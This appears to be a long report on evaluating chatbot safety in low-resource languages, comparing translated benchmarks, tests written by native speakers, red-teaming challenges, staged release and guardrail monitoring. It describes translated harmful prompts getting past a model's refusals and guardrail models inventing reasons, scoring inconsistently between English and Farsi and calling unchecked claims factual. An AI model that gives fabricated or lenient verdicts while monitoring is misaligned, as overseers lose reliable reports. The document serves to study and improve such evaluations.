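A buyer comparing suppliers needs a translated test to rank competing chatbots correctly. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with 250 prompts in five languages. They translated the prompts into another language and back, then had an LLM judge compare answers from two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma2 9B. They measured the gap between the models' win rates, which is 0 if each wins half the comparisons and 1 if one wins them all. Translating with Google Translate moved the gap by an average of 0.02. Translating with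 Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family as Aya Expanse 8B, moved it by 0.14, and most of the translations favoured the 8B model. A buyer would do well to avoid translating a test with a model from the same family as the one being tested.

A certifier can draw only limited conclusions from the work by Rajaee and colleagues. Their comparison with human translation covers 25 languages, so the reassuring averages are not direct evidence about the other 170 or so. Translation quality was also lower for less common languages. On chrF++, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and a human's out of 100, NLLB averaged 52.5 for the languages XLM-R had seen most in training and 40.3 for those XLM-R had never seen.

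The models were also old, the newest from 2024, and all four tests measured understanding, not safety. On a test with fixed options, a model can often pick the right answer even when the question is clumsily translated. But if a clumsy translation removes the danger from a harmful prompt, the model will give a harmless answer and pass the safety test. Rajaee and colleagues themselves conclude that machine translation is "not yet a fully reliable method" for evaluating multilingual models.

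They still make a good case for using it. When they compared the low-resource languages in the original tests with the many more in their translated versions, the original selection usually made models look better than they were. On the cause-and-effect test, where guessing would earn 50%, one model, BLOOMz, averaged 63.0% in the original low-resource languages and 54.3% in the larger group. Poor translation may explain part of the drop, but a certifier who looked only at languages with human-made tests would probably have been too optimistic about the rest.

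### A translated collection of safety tests

The October 2026 work by Al Sahili and colleagues deals with safety directly and uses newer translators. Its seven English sources include harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, real conversations and mathematics problems. "Reasoning-guided" refers to how the team chose the translator. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of instructions, and the team tried each with five translation models on 70 items in Thai. They chose GPT-5-mini, with instructions not to make any prompt safer or more harmful than the original. It produced correctly structured output for 68 of the 70 items. GPT-5.1 did so for all 70 with the same instructions, but would have cost $145 for the full collection instead of $97, a difference that would probably be worth paying for a certifier.

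Two of the sources, the real conversations and the disguised requests, had 978 failed translations in total. The team had GPT-4o translate these again from the English originals, so that gaps in the first attempt would not carry over. The first round of retranslation fixed 392, and further rounds raised coverage to 99.94%, leaving four of the 6,820 intended translations missing, three of them in Bengali.

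Coverage here means only that the output had the right form, with no missing messages or empty fields. A separate check of the whole collection found that 274 supposed translations, 1.2% of those checked, were still in English. Most were short XSTest questions, and the team excluded all 274 from its comparisons.

To check whether the translations preserved meaning, the team had another model, Gemma-3-12B, label each safety prompt as harmful or benign in English and in each translation. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation. Translation may not have caused most of these changes, since the model's labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Given each translation beside its source, the model judged that 99.6% kept the intended meaning, but the team warns that such judges are lenient.

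Only bilingual people can settle the matter. The team has designed a check of 15 items per language but had no verified results when the paper came out. All 11 languages have tens of millions of speakers. The work therefore shows that a small team can cheaply produce a large translated safety test and keep honest records of what failed, but it doesn't show how well the method would work in a language with two million speakers.

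### A two-hour check on one computer

In September 2026, Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, published a much smaller study that a health service could copy. It used 100 prompts from HarmBench, an English red-teaming benchmark, including 25 copyright prompts that Gaikwad later dropped. The translation model NLLB translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B answered them, and a small guardrail model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Everything ran on one consumer machine in about two hours.

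None of the 75 remaining prompts drew an unsafe answer in English. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 did (9.3%), with five to eight in each language. The rate ranged across these languages from 2% to 8% for plain requests and from 12% to 24% for requests in HarmBench's "contextual" set, which include background text. The samples are too small to rank the five languages, but the difference from English is unlikely to be due to chance.

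Nobody who spoke the languages checked Llama Guard's labels. The 24% rate for contextual prompts in Yoruba comes from six answers labelled dangerous, which a Yoruba speaker could have read in minutes. Reading all 75 Yoruba answers would have taken longer, perhaps an afternoon, but would also have caught any dangerous answers that Llama Guard had labelled safe. Gaikwad did check the translations to some extent by keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed, which changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

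Gaikwad mainly argues that automated tests need evaluators from other backgrounds to extend their lists of harms, and does not present the probe as a replacement for tests by local experts. The health service could use the probe as a first step, with its own chatbot in place of Llama and the midwives reading every answer. It would need to replace most of HarmBench's prompts, which are about subjects such as weapons and cybercrime, with medical ones. If NLLB does not cover the language, the midwives would have to translate the prompts too.

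Public agencies are also interested in cheap, broad coverage. According to Slator's *German Gov-Backed AI Benchmark Tracks Large Language Models in 200 Languages*, Germany's development ministry helped build a public leaderboard for up to 200 languages from existing multilingual tests. The prototype used only ten examples for each combination of model, task and language. A sample that small may help direct public funding, but it is far too small to justify approving a product.

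### When machines translate the language badly

The practical objection to translating existing tests is that machines translate worst into the languages that most need tests, and the evidence supports it. Reviewers for Hawkins and colleagues sampled the English translations of models' answers and judged 91% to 99% of them accurate for six languages, but only 74% for Irish and for Tagalog. At that rate, about one answer in four reaches the grader with its meaning changed. Rajaee and colleagues had an LLM count the serious errors in their cause-and-effect items, each only a few short sentences long. It found an average of 0.67 per item in Italian and 2.30 in Quechua.

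A supporter of translation can reply that a machine need not have the last word. Several teams have proposed ways to improve its drafts.

Yukhymenko and colleagues have an LLM produce several translations of each item. A model then either merges them into a single version or ranks them several times and corrects the winner. The order changes for each ranking because LLM judges tend to favour certain positions. The team translated four well-known benchmarks into eight Eastern and Southern European languages. Models scored between 0.9 and 3.4 points higher on average on these versions than on older translations of the same tests. Higher scores are only indirect evidence of better translation, but a separate LLM judge also preferred the new versions in the three languages it compared. On one Bulgarian test, an earlier version made with the help of professional translators still gave better results.

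A second kind of repair uses automatic checks to pick out doubtful translations for people to review. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge scores each translation and marks the faulty passages. Anything that scores below 98 goes back for correction and a second score. People review every item that fails again and spot-check 20% of those that pass after correction. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited five benchmarks in 20 European languages with automatic quality scores and an LLM that marked errors. Both methods found the worst translations in the same benchmarks. The team recommends using such checks to decide what to review first, "complementing, not replacing, human gold standards".

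Deleting bad items is less dependable. Rajaee and colleagues removed every item with more than two serious errors, hoping to bring scores on machine translations closer to scores on human ones. The gap narrowed in 12 of the 35 combinations of test and language in their table, widened in four and stayed the same in 19, though many of those 19 had little or no gap to close.

All of these repairs require a model that is good enough at the language to detect a bad sentence. The European languages in these studies have enough digital text for that. The health service's language may not, and a judge model that is weak in the language could give nonsense a high score. In that case, people have to do most of the checking. Kreutzer and colleagues prefer prompts originally written in the target language. Where that is impossible, they advise testers to edit and localise the translations, and to measure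 and report their quality on a sample.

A sensible plan for the two midwives might be to have a machine draft about 300 items, check the emergency questions first, and review each other's corrections. They could then produce every item in both dialects, in both Latin letters and the traditional script. The health service could compare results across these matched versions to see whether the chatbot does worse in one dialect or script, much as Khullar and colleagues did for scripts.

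A trial batch of 50 items would be a wise start. If the midwives correct only a word here and there, translation will save them weeks. If they have to rewrite most of the items, it will save them little work, and they could spend the same hours writing questions that their own patients ask.

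## The case for building tests with speakers of the language

Instead of working from the English test, the midwives could write their own questions from the start. Supporters of native-authored tests think this is a better use of their time. They argue that only someone who lives among the patients knows what they will ask, how they will phrase it and which wrong answers would do harm.

"Can I drink coffee during TB treatment?" is a real question to an Indian health chatbot. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the material collected for Samiksha, a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Tuberculosis is far more common in India than in the United States, so someone writing an American health test has little reason to ask about living with it. Translating that test into Hindi would not add the coffee question, or another from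 the same logs about which days pregnant women get their check-ups under a scheme called Magare Karam.

Other Samiksha questions concern family life. One Hindi speaker wrote that the older women at home want a newborn breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and asked what to do. The older women's advice matches the World Health Organization's recommendation to start within an hour of birth. A chatbot that treated every family tradition as a myth would answer badly, and an outsider drawing up a list of myths would probably not think of this case.

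The harms can be just as local. In Google's Amplify Initiative, health workers, teachers, lawyers and other professionals in five African countries wrote queries likely to provoke harmful answers. The examples in *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) include a Ugandan claim that people who have sex standing up cannot catch HIV and a Malawian claim that greeting a person with albinism causes madness. Google's announcement, also titled *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025), describes a query about a type of clay that some Ugandan women eat during pregnancy. That question belongs in any test of a maternal-health chatbot in Uganda, but an outsider working from a general list of hazards would have no reason to write it.

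Wording is even harder to import. A translator working from "my waters have broken" may well choose the medical dictionary term. A woman in Malawi may instead use a phrase that a model could translate as "thrown away water", and a test without that phrase can't show whether the chatbot understands her.

All of this evidence consists of examples. Hamna and colleagues did not run a translated American test alongside their own, so nobody knows how many of their questions a translated test would have missed. A good translator could also add the clay and the coffee while adapting the items. Supporters of native tests would answer that she has to know about them first, and that if she adds questions from her own knowledge, she is writing a native test.

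### Building Samiksha, step by step

Karya (which pays people in low-income communities for data work), the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India built Samiksha between June and August 2025. They began by interviewing five Indian civil-society organisations that work in health, four of which already ran chatbots. They had planned to ask each one for prompts with ideal answers. The organisations were willing to help but too busy for that, so the team held a few sessions of loose conversation instead, each about an hour long.

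The researchers drew 15 themes from the notes and merged them into eight topics, such as maternal health, infectious disease and care of the elderly, with a ninth category for everything else. They then wrote sample questions for each topic, including the ones about fasting for Shivratri and the indiscreet gynaecologist. The questions reflect what the organisations had told the researchers and did not come directly from users.

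Fifteen people, five native speakers of each language, then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. Karya asked them to write what they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, to include the background, and to leave out personal details. They could skip any topic. Most had done only transcription, translation and similar work before, and found such an open task difficult. Coordinators coached them individually and steered them away from questions that sounded like a textbook.

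The same people also adapted 260 English questions from chatbot logs into each language, but the team left these out of the evaluation. Many made no sense outside the original conversation, or mentioned medicines and schemes that people in another state would not recognise. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya, a contraceptive pill that Indian public clinics supply and whose name means "shadow" in Hindi. A midwife would have recognised it, but Karya's writers were not health workers.

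The researchers also based the scoring on the interviews. The organisations wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details first, use everyday words, reassure without prescribing, and take into account that patients make decisions within families. The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: whether an answer is clear, is helpful, seems accurate, and is complete without being long-winded. For each criterion, raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken explanation. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred.

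The tests had no model answers to mark against, because writing them would have taken a great deal of expert time and many of the questions have no single right answer. The tests also left out the organisations' first wish, which was for chatbots to ask questions back. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so no criterion rewarded this, even though the best reply in maternal health may be a question such as "how many weeks pregnant are you?"

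Finally, the team ran all 810 questions through three models: Sarvam-M from the Indian developer Sarvam, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, applied the same criteria.

The human raters liked Qwen3's answers best and Llama's least, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M's highest. Both LLM judges gave nearly everything close to full marks. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. People marked answers down for missing information and small factual errors that the LLM judges missed. Newer judges may do better, but on this evidence Samiksha's questions are cheap to reuse, while scoring the answers is still expensive because it needs human raters. Hamna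 and colleagues suggest using LLM judges to sort the answers and people to check the most important ones.

A certifier would need more than Samiksha provides. Its raters were ordinary users, and they said they found accuracy hard to judge. Their ratings show which answers people find clear and useful, but the paper calls for separate expert criteria for accuracy and safety. The question writers also tended to write calm requests for information, with few urgent problems. For the invented health service, the questions about bleeding, fever and reduced movement of the baby should therefore come from the midwives and their case notes.

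### Where a list of harms can come from

Samiksha sorts questions by health topic and has no list of things a chatbot must not do. Three other projects had to write such a list, called a harm taxonomy, for places that the usual taxonomies neglect. One started with professionals, another with posts on local web forums, and the third with legal texts.

#### Professionals

The Amplify team and its local partners first chose sensitive fields, such as health and education, and divided them into topics, partly using World Health Organization lists. Local researchers also helped choose and validate five themes, including misinformation, stereotypes and hate speech. The professionals then wrote queries in an Android app and labelled each with a topic, a theme and any social group it concerned. In all, 155 people wrote 8,091 queries. More than 60% were in English, and the rest were in six African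 languages.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) turned part of this collection into a test for guardrail models, using only English queries. For each one, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave in the query's country, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations into African languages.

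The experts therefore raised the concerns, but a language model wrote the norms. Software checked the form of the English rules, such as whether there were enough of them, but not whether a Malawian nurse would agree with them. The African-language items are all machine translations rather than text written by native speakers.

Checking the translations was also difficult. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, reviewed 20 items each. The team used these reviews to set a minimum score on an automatic quality measure, then applied that minimum to every language. This left only 98 of 388 Igbo items and removed Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, altogether. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages.

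Even so, the results are some reason for caution about relying on English tests. On F1, which balances missed violations against false alarms, DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98.4 out of 100 in English and 80.6 when both rules and conversations were in African languages. Llama Guard 3 fell from 50.2 to 37.6. Poor translation may account for some of the drop, since a translation that scores just above the pass mark can still contain errors.

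#### Local web forums

RabakBench, from Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, starts with how people actually write. Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) collected forum comments in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and reworded some as requests to a chatbot. They added prompts that two language models had devised to fool existing filters, after a person removed any that sounded wrong. This gave them 1,341 Singlish items.

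A locally made taxonomy can leave out the same people as local law does. The team's taxonomy has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four have two levels of severity. The team defined hate using the groups protected by Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment. Sexuality is on neither list, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult, a category with no higher level of severity.

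Language models did most of the labelling, although the paper's title includes the phrase "human-in-the-loop". Six Singlish speakers labelled 50 examples, and the team chose the three models that agreed with them best to label the whole set by majority vote. Agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but 50 examples are few for six categories.

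One phrase shows how hard it is to get the labels right. Chua and colleagues explain that Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track", meaning in front of a metro train, to express frustration, and that most filters wrongly treat it as a serious risk of self-harm. Yet their instructions to the LLM labellers list nearly the same phrase, about failing exams, as an example of suicidal thoughts. The study's main measure counts only whether a filter flags a text at all, so a filter that flagged that example would be scored as correct.

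GPT-4o mini translated the set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which brought it to 5,364 items. The best two of 13 filters had an average F1 score of about 82. WildGuard, which had averaged 86 on English benchmarks, scored 47. AWS Bedrock's filter scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in Chinese and in Tamil. The Tamil results may be less reliable, because Tamil speakers rated the translations 2.5 out of 5 on average.

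*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a later benchmark for Southeast Asia, raises the further problem that forum posts mainly show how people talk to each other, which may differ from how they talk to a chatbot. For a health service, the posts are probably most useful as a source of vocabulary.

#### Legal texts

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its taxonomy from 17 laws, draft laws, guidelines and policy documents on AI, covering 13 language settings. GPT-5 read each document in its original language, one article at a time, and extracted anything that worked as a safety rule. A second step grouped the rules for each language into categories. Language models then wrote prompts that broke each rule and similar prompts that did not. Five models voted on the labels, and an item stayed in only if at least four agreed.

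When the team repeated the extraction five times for five of the languages, every category and 98.6% of the rules kept the same meaning. Lawyers and researchers in AI regulation found that the rules closely matched the documents. People who labelled a sample of the finished items agreed with the official label 81.6% of the time.

The rules were also useful for testing filters. Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of plain violations but only 3% of those written as professional or official enquiries. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each item, caught 94% and 72%, respectively. The filters also differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

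Every language in BabelSafe is a major one with a government that writes AI policy in it. Governments rarely write AI policy in a language with two million speakers. Laws also describe what a state wants to prevent, and would not mention a practice such as eating clay during pregnancy.

The health service could still apply the method to its own maternal-care protocol, which already states which symptoms need a nurse the same day. The midwives could add local foods, remedies and rumours, and patients' messages could show how people phrase them. UbuntuGuard left the approval of rules to software, but a qualified person should approve each rule before anyone writes test items from it.

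### Public challenges and developers' own tests

Speakers can also attack a model directly, without writing a fixed test first. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four models to give culturally biased answers. They worked in English and their own languages.

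A speaker of the language who takes part in a red-teaming event can follow up an evasive answer, which a fixed list of prompts can't do, and can recognise an insulting stereotype that a foreign tester would miss. The number of successful attacks is harder to use because it depends on who came and how hard they tried. A lower number the next year might mean that the model is safer or that the participants were tired. Organisers can make results comparable between years by turning the successful conversations into fixed test items. A health service could do the same on a small scale with a dozen mothers in an afternoon.

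A developer can pay for a test of this kind. For IndQA, released in November 2025, OpenAI worked with 261 experts across India to produce 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as food, law, literature and everyday life. Each question comes with an expert's own criteria for marking the answer, whereas Samiksha's raters applied the same four criteria to every question. However, IndQA tests cultural knowledge and has no section on health or safety.

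OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its own best models had failed. This leaves room to measure progress but, as the company acknowledged, makes comparisons with other developers' models unreliable. If a buyer uses the test on an OpenAI model, the model's developer has also chosen the subjects and seen all the questions.

### Time, money and ownership

Questions written by speakers of the language can be cheap. Karya paid Rs 10 for each question and Rs 20 for each rating task. The 810 questions cost Rs 8,100 in piece rates, or about $95 at 2025 exchange rates. Rating every answer and comparing every pair once would cost Rs 97,200, or about $1,100. Per item, writing the questions cost nearly 30 times as much as the machine translation that Al Sahili and colleagues costed, but both sums are tiny compared with the price of a health service's contract.

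Those figures leave out the coordinators, trainers and researchers, who probably cost much more. A writer who produced 54 questions earned Rs 540, or about $6, which works out to Rs 120 an hour at five minutes a question and Rs 40 an hour at 15 minutes. An hourly rate would be fairer than a piece rate, since coordinators wanted detailed, realistic questions and sent work back for revision. The five civil-society organisations received nothing, but the team plans to devise a way to pay them as the project grows.

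Experts take longer to find. Amplify's writing periods usually lasted two to four weeks, but followed months of work on partnerships, topics and training. The project trained 259 people, and 155 became authors, so an organiser should train more people than the test needs. Experienced professionals were often too busy to take part. Younger ones with at least three years' experience were easier to recruit, but Rashid and colleagues noticed a slight drop in quality. Contributors could receive money, certificates and credit as named authors.

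Consent matters most when a test includes real messages. Two of the organisations behind Samiksha shared questions from their chatbots with users' informed consent, and the researchers removed personal details. In a language with two million speakers, removing names may not be enough, because neighbours could recognise a woman from a rare complication and the name of a small town. The midwives could change such details or combine several cases into one.

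Owning a dataset gives a community less control than it seems to if the licence is generous. WAXAL is a collection of recorded speech in 21 African languages for training AI, launched in February 2026. According to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*, local partners such as Makerere University own the data but have released it under licences that permit commercial use. That makes sense for data meant for training. But the owner of a safety test needs to be able to refuse permission, because a supplier that trains on the questions spoils them. The health service might give ownership of the test to a local university or midwives' association, which would license it for testing only and charge a fee for each use to pay for new questions.

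### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of these panels is that they are small and unusual. Samiksha's 15 writers were between 19 and 36, 14 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They were the right age to represent users of a maternal-health service, but too highly educated. Each wrote about 54 questions, so one person's habits affect a fifth of the test in that person's language. The sample questions also influenced the writers, several of whom wrote about rat bites after seeing one about snakebite.

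Supporters can reply that a test doesn't need a representative panel to find a fault, because a dangerous answer is a fault whoever asked the question. This is a good defence of using the test to find problems, but not of relying on its overall score. A 95% pass rate on questions from 15 regular chatbot users does not mean that 95% of patients' questions will get a safe answer.

Communities also disagree among themselves. One of Samiksha's organisations favoured reassurance, even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers liked short answers, while patients liked long ones. In Singapore, professional linguists went through three rounds of choosing the best Malay translations of 20 Singlish sentences. Their choices overlapped by 25% in the first round and by only 55% in the last.

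Testers can simply record disagreements over tone, which do little harm, but disagreements over what counts as harm are more serious. Some elders may object to a chatbot that explains contraception to an unmarried girl, while the health service would consider a refusal harmful. Supporters of native tests can fairly point out that an imported taxonomy also reflects one side of such disputes, but not openly. The community can't settle this dispute, because it is divided. The health service would have to follow its clinical and legal duties and include young women among the people writing the questions.

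Another drawback is that scores are hard to compare between languages when each test is written separately, because the tests lack the matched items of a translated one. OpenAI warned against comparing IndQA's scores between languages for this reason. The usual remedy is to write questions in the local language first and then translate them. SEA-SafeguardBench pairs each item in its seven Southeast Asian languages with an English version, and native speakers wrote or checked all the items. The midwives could likewise write questions in their patients' language and translate them into the national one. The health service could then check whether the gap between the chatbot's scores in the two languages is within the contract's limit, using questions that its own patients would ask. Comparing its chatbot with products in other countries would still require a shared test.

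A published test may also leak into training data. Amplify's queries, UbuntuGuard and RabakBench are all public, and in a language with little text on the web, a few hundred questions could make up a noticeable share of what a model learns. BabelSafe gives a sense of how much training on similar items can help. It trained its own filter on 31,000 of its items, and that filter got the best F1 scores on the held-out test items. The filter also had the highest average on six other benchmarks, so it had learned more than the style of one test, but a buyer who saw only its BabelSafe scores could not have known that.

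MLCommons handles this by hiding its prompts, and a small project can do the same. The midwives might publish 50 questions so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep 250 hidden. But outsiders can't check the hidden questions for mistakes unless the owner shows them to a few reviewers who agree not to share them.

The work can also distress the people who do it. Writing hate speech for a test means thinking it up and reading it for days. RabakBench's annotators could opt out of sensitive tasks, and Samiksha's writers could skip topics. Letting a language model draft the worst material spares people some of this, but loses part of what speakers were there to provide. Health questions can be distressing too, since a midwife who writes 20 items about stillbirth may be remembering a different family with each one. With only two midwives, each is also less free to opt out, because nobody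 else can do the work. The health service could at least pay them for skipped items and spread the hardest ones over several weeks.

Even careful writers can't think of every question. Hamna and colleagues recommend adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums, where more urgent problems turn up. A language that has never had a health chatbot has no such logs, and the only way to get them is to let some patients use a chatbot.

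## The case for limited release and monitoring

Supporters of limited release would let a small group of patients use the chatbot early, under tight restrictions, while people who speak the language read the conversations. They argue that nobody can predict how patients and the chatbot will interact until patients start using it.

Before launch, Jha and colleagues, who developed the MATRI chatbot, ran 781 saved questions from real users through several versions of it. The versions that screened for emergencies were worse at replying in the user's own language, because the fixed messages telling women to seek care existed only in English. A woman who wrote in Assamese about heavy bleeding might have received an urgent message she couldn't read. The team's separate emergency test would have missed this because it scored only whether the chatbot recognised how urgent each case was.

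Chatbots also change after a test. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) mentions two errors in AI translations that could have led to deaths. Three months later, the same systems no longer made them. An update could also introduce such an error, and a test done before launch would not catch it.

People already use AI systems without waiting for certification. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and found that people were already using language models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists where these are scarce. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, patients already ask general-purpose chatbots about pregnancy symptoms and abortion. If the health service withholds its own chatbot, some patients will probably ask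 one that has no link to a midwife and whose mistakes the service will never see.

Supporters add that withholding a useful service does harm too. The best evidence comes from Kenya, where the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in English and Swahili. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed 6,139 women from 40 health facilities, half of which offered PROMPTS. Women at those facilities did better in five areas, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care, but the gains were small, between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, and it was too small to measure effects on health itself.

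This is weaker support for releasing an open-ended chatbot than it looks, because PROMPTS consisted largely of reminders and advice that people had written in advance, along with a helpdesk. The health service could offer patients reminders in their own language without having a model write any of the text. By waiting for the chatbot, patients therefore lose only the extra benefit of free conversation, which the Kenyan trial did not measure.

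### Releasing in stages

In the safest first stage, the model only drafts replies, and a midwife corrects and sends them. The midwives' corrections would also give the health service its first collection of real questions with approved answers. The International Rescue Committee uses AI in a similar supporting role on Signpost, its information service for displaced people, which works in more than 25 languages. A Signpost planning document set a May 2025 deadline for a risk assessment framework to help staff recommend whether AI should answer clients directly.

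In the second stage, health workers could use the chatbot themselves. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a trial in Rajasthan with 20 community health workers and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them. When the bot could not answer a question, the nurse-midwives agreed on a reply, which was then added to its knowledge base. The health workers generally trusted the bot, partly because it told them when it could not answer. They could also recognise some bad answers that a first-time mother might miss.

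Third, a small number of patients would use the system. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* (Munjral, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan for a WhatsApp service that sends women weekly advice. A panel of local women reviews the messages, and 15 to 20 pregnant women and new mothers try them. The service then opens at five health facilities, then at others in three districts, and finally across ten districts.

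The plan ties each phase to a range of months, but enrollment grew faster than planned. By August 2025, the phase for improving the service was still under way, yet 201,813 women had enrolled, about 90% of the 225,000 the project hoped to reach in its final phase. This is probably harmless for prewritten messages, but the decision to expand a chatbot that composes its own answers should depend on its results rather than on dates. A pilot can also be large from the start. eHealth Africa reports plans to test PROMPTS with 25,000 mothers in the Nigerian state of Kano, after Jacaranda extended the helpdesk's language model to Hausa and Yoruba.

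The health service could set the following rules before the first patient signs up:

- **Tasks.** The chatbot answers routine questions only, and sends fixed messages for emergencies. It checks for danger signs twice, once when the patient writes and again after drafting a reply. MATRI does this, and 160 of the 263 cases it escalated in testing came from the second check.
- **Handover.** A patient can reach a person at any point. PROMPTS answered about 86% of messages automatically and passed the rest to trained staff, who worked around the clock and replied to urgent cases within a minute. Two midwives can't do that, so the chatbot might open only during clinic hours and give the emergency number at night.
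- **Review.** Speakers of both dialects read a random sample of conversations every week, as well as every conversation that the chatbot flagged. How many they need to read depends on how rare the failures are.
- **Complaints.** Patients can complain in their own language, by voice message if they prefer, to someone who does not work for the supplier. PROMPTS has an anonymous feedback channel for women, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*.
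- **Stopping.** One missed emergency pauses the chatbot until a clinician has found the cause. So does a week in which nobody reads the sample.
- **Widening.** The group grows, say from 20 women to 100 and then to one clinic, only after a set number of reviewed conversations without a serious failure. A new dialect, script or task starts again with a small group.

Writing the stopping rule early is important because managers will find it much harder to switch off a service once it is popular. The rule also commits the health service to something it can check, whereas a promise to "monitor closely" doesn't specify when to act.

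### What monitoring needs in the language

To review conversations in a language, the health service first has to find them. Programs that identify languages often fail on short messages, on text in Latin letters and on languages that resemble a larger neighbour. In their offline experiments, Jha and colleagues used langdetect, a free program whose standard list of languages includes Bengali but not Assamese. The two languages share most of their script, so langdetect would probably label Assamese messages as Bengali. In the invented case, the program might label most messages as the national language, and the weekly report would then show almost no traffic in the language the health service most wants to monitor. Asking each woman for her language and dialect when she signs up would be more reliable.

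Translation is another weak point. Part of MATRI's emergency screening compares an English translation of the message with a list of 22 emergency symptoms. If the translation turns a danger sign into something harmless, the screening misses it, and so will a supervisor who reads the log in English translation. Reviewers therefore have to read the original messages.

Reviewers also need categories for what they find. MATRI's weekly reviewers note the topic, possible missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms, and technical faults such as ignoring earlier messages, then add examples and recommend changes to the system. Jha and colleagues revised the procedure as new kinds of failure appeared, and they do not treat the reviewers' risk labels as clinical judgements, so they publish no safety rate from the monitoring. This approach is sensible for improving a product, but a certifier who wants a safety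 rate would need clinicians to grade a random sample using fixed definitions.

Reading every conversation soon becomes impossible, so many services use a guardrail model to screen them. Mozilla.ai, an open-source AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, tested how well this screening works in languages other than English.

### Guardrails in English and Farsi

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, each in English and in a human-checked Farsi translation. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60. Three guardrails then judged whether each answer followed a written policy on matters such as accuracy, safety and dignity, using equivalent English and Farsi versions of the policy. An author fluent in Farsi also scored the answers.

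A guardrail should give an answer the same score whichever language the policy is in. Glider, one of the three guardrails, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers. A second, based on GPT-5-nano, gives only a pass or a fail and changed its verdict for about 15% of answers. This second guardrail failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy but three under the Farsi one.

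The third, FlowJudge, looked far steadier because its scores changed by two points or more for only three answers. But it was also lenient, and its scores obscured the problem that monitoring most needs to find. The table gives average scores out of 5, where 5 is safest, with the policy in English.

| Model | Human, English answers | Human, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
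|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human scorer rated all three models lower in Farsi than in English, but FlowJudge rated two of them higher in Farsi. A health service that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that those two models served its Farsi speakers better than its English speakers.

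The guardrails invented some of their reasons. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and FlowJudge criticised another for discouraging medical help when the answer had not done so. This happened more often when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. The guardrails also described claims as factual without any means of checking them. When asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal, the models gave inconsistent answers of around 15 and 30 days, yet FlowJudge praised one of the replies as factual.

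The experiment was small, with one human scorer and two guardrails that ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Guardrails may well do worse in a language with two million speakers than in Farsi, which has tens of millions and plenty of text online. Newer models should do better, but a guardrail has to be cheap enough to run on every message, so services tend to choose small ones.

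Mozilla.ai's follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), tested guardrails that could search the web. Thirty-five people at a conference compared verdicts with and without search, and 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. In one case, the search exposed a factual error the guardrail had otherwise missed. The way the team wrote its policies may be more useful to a health service. Native speakers first scored answers to refugees' questions in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish Sorani and Pashto, and the team then turned recurring failures into rules. For example, advising a political refugee to contact her home country's embassy sounds harmless but could expose her to arrest.

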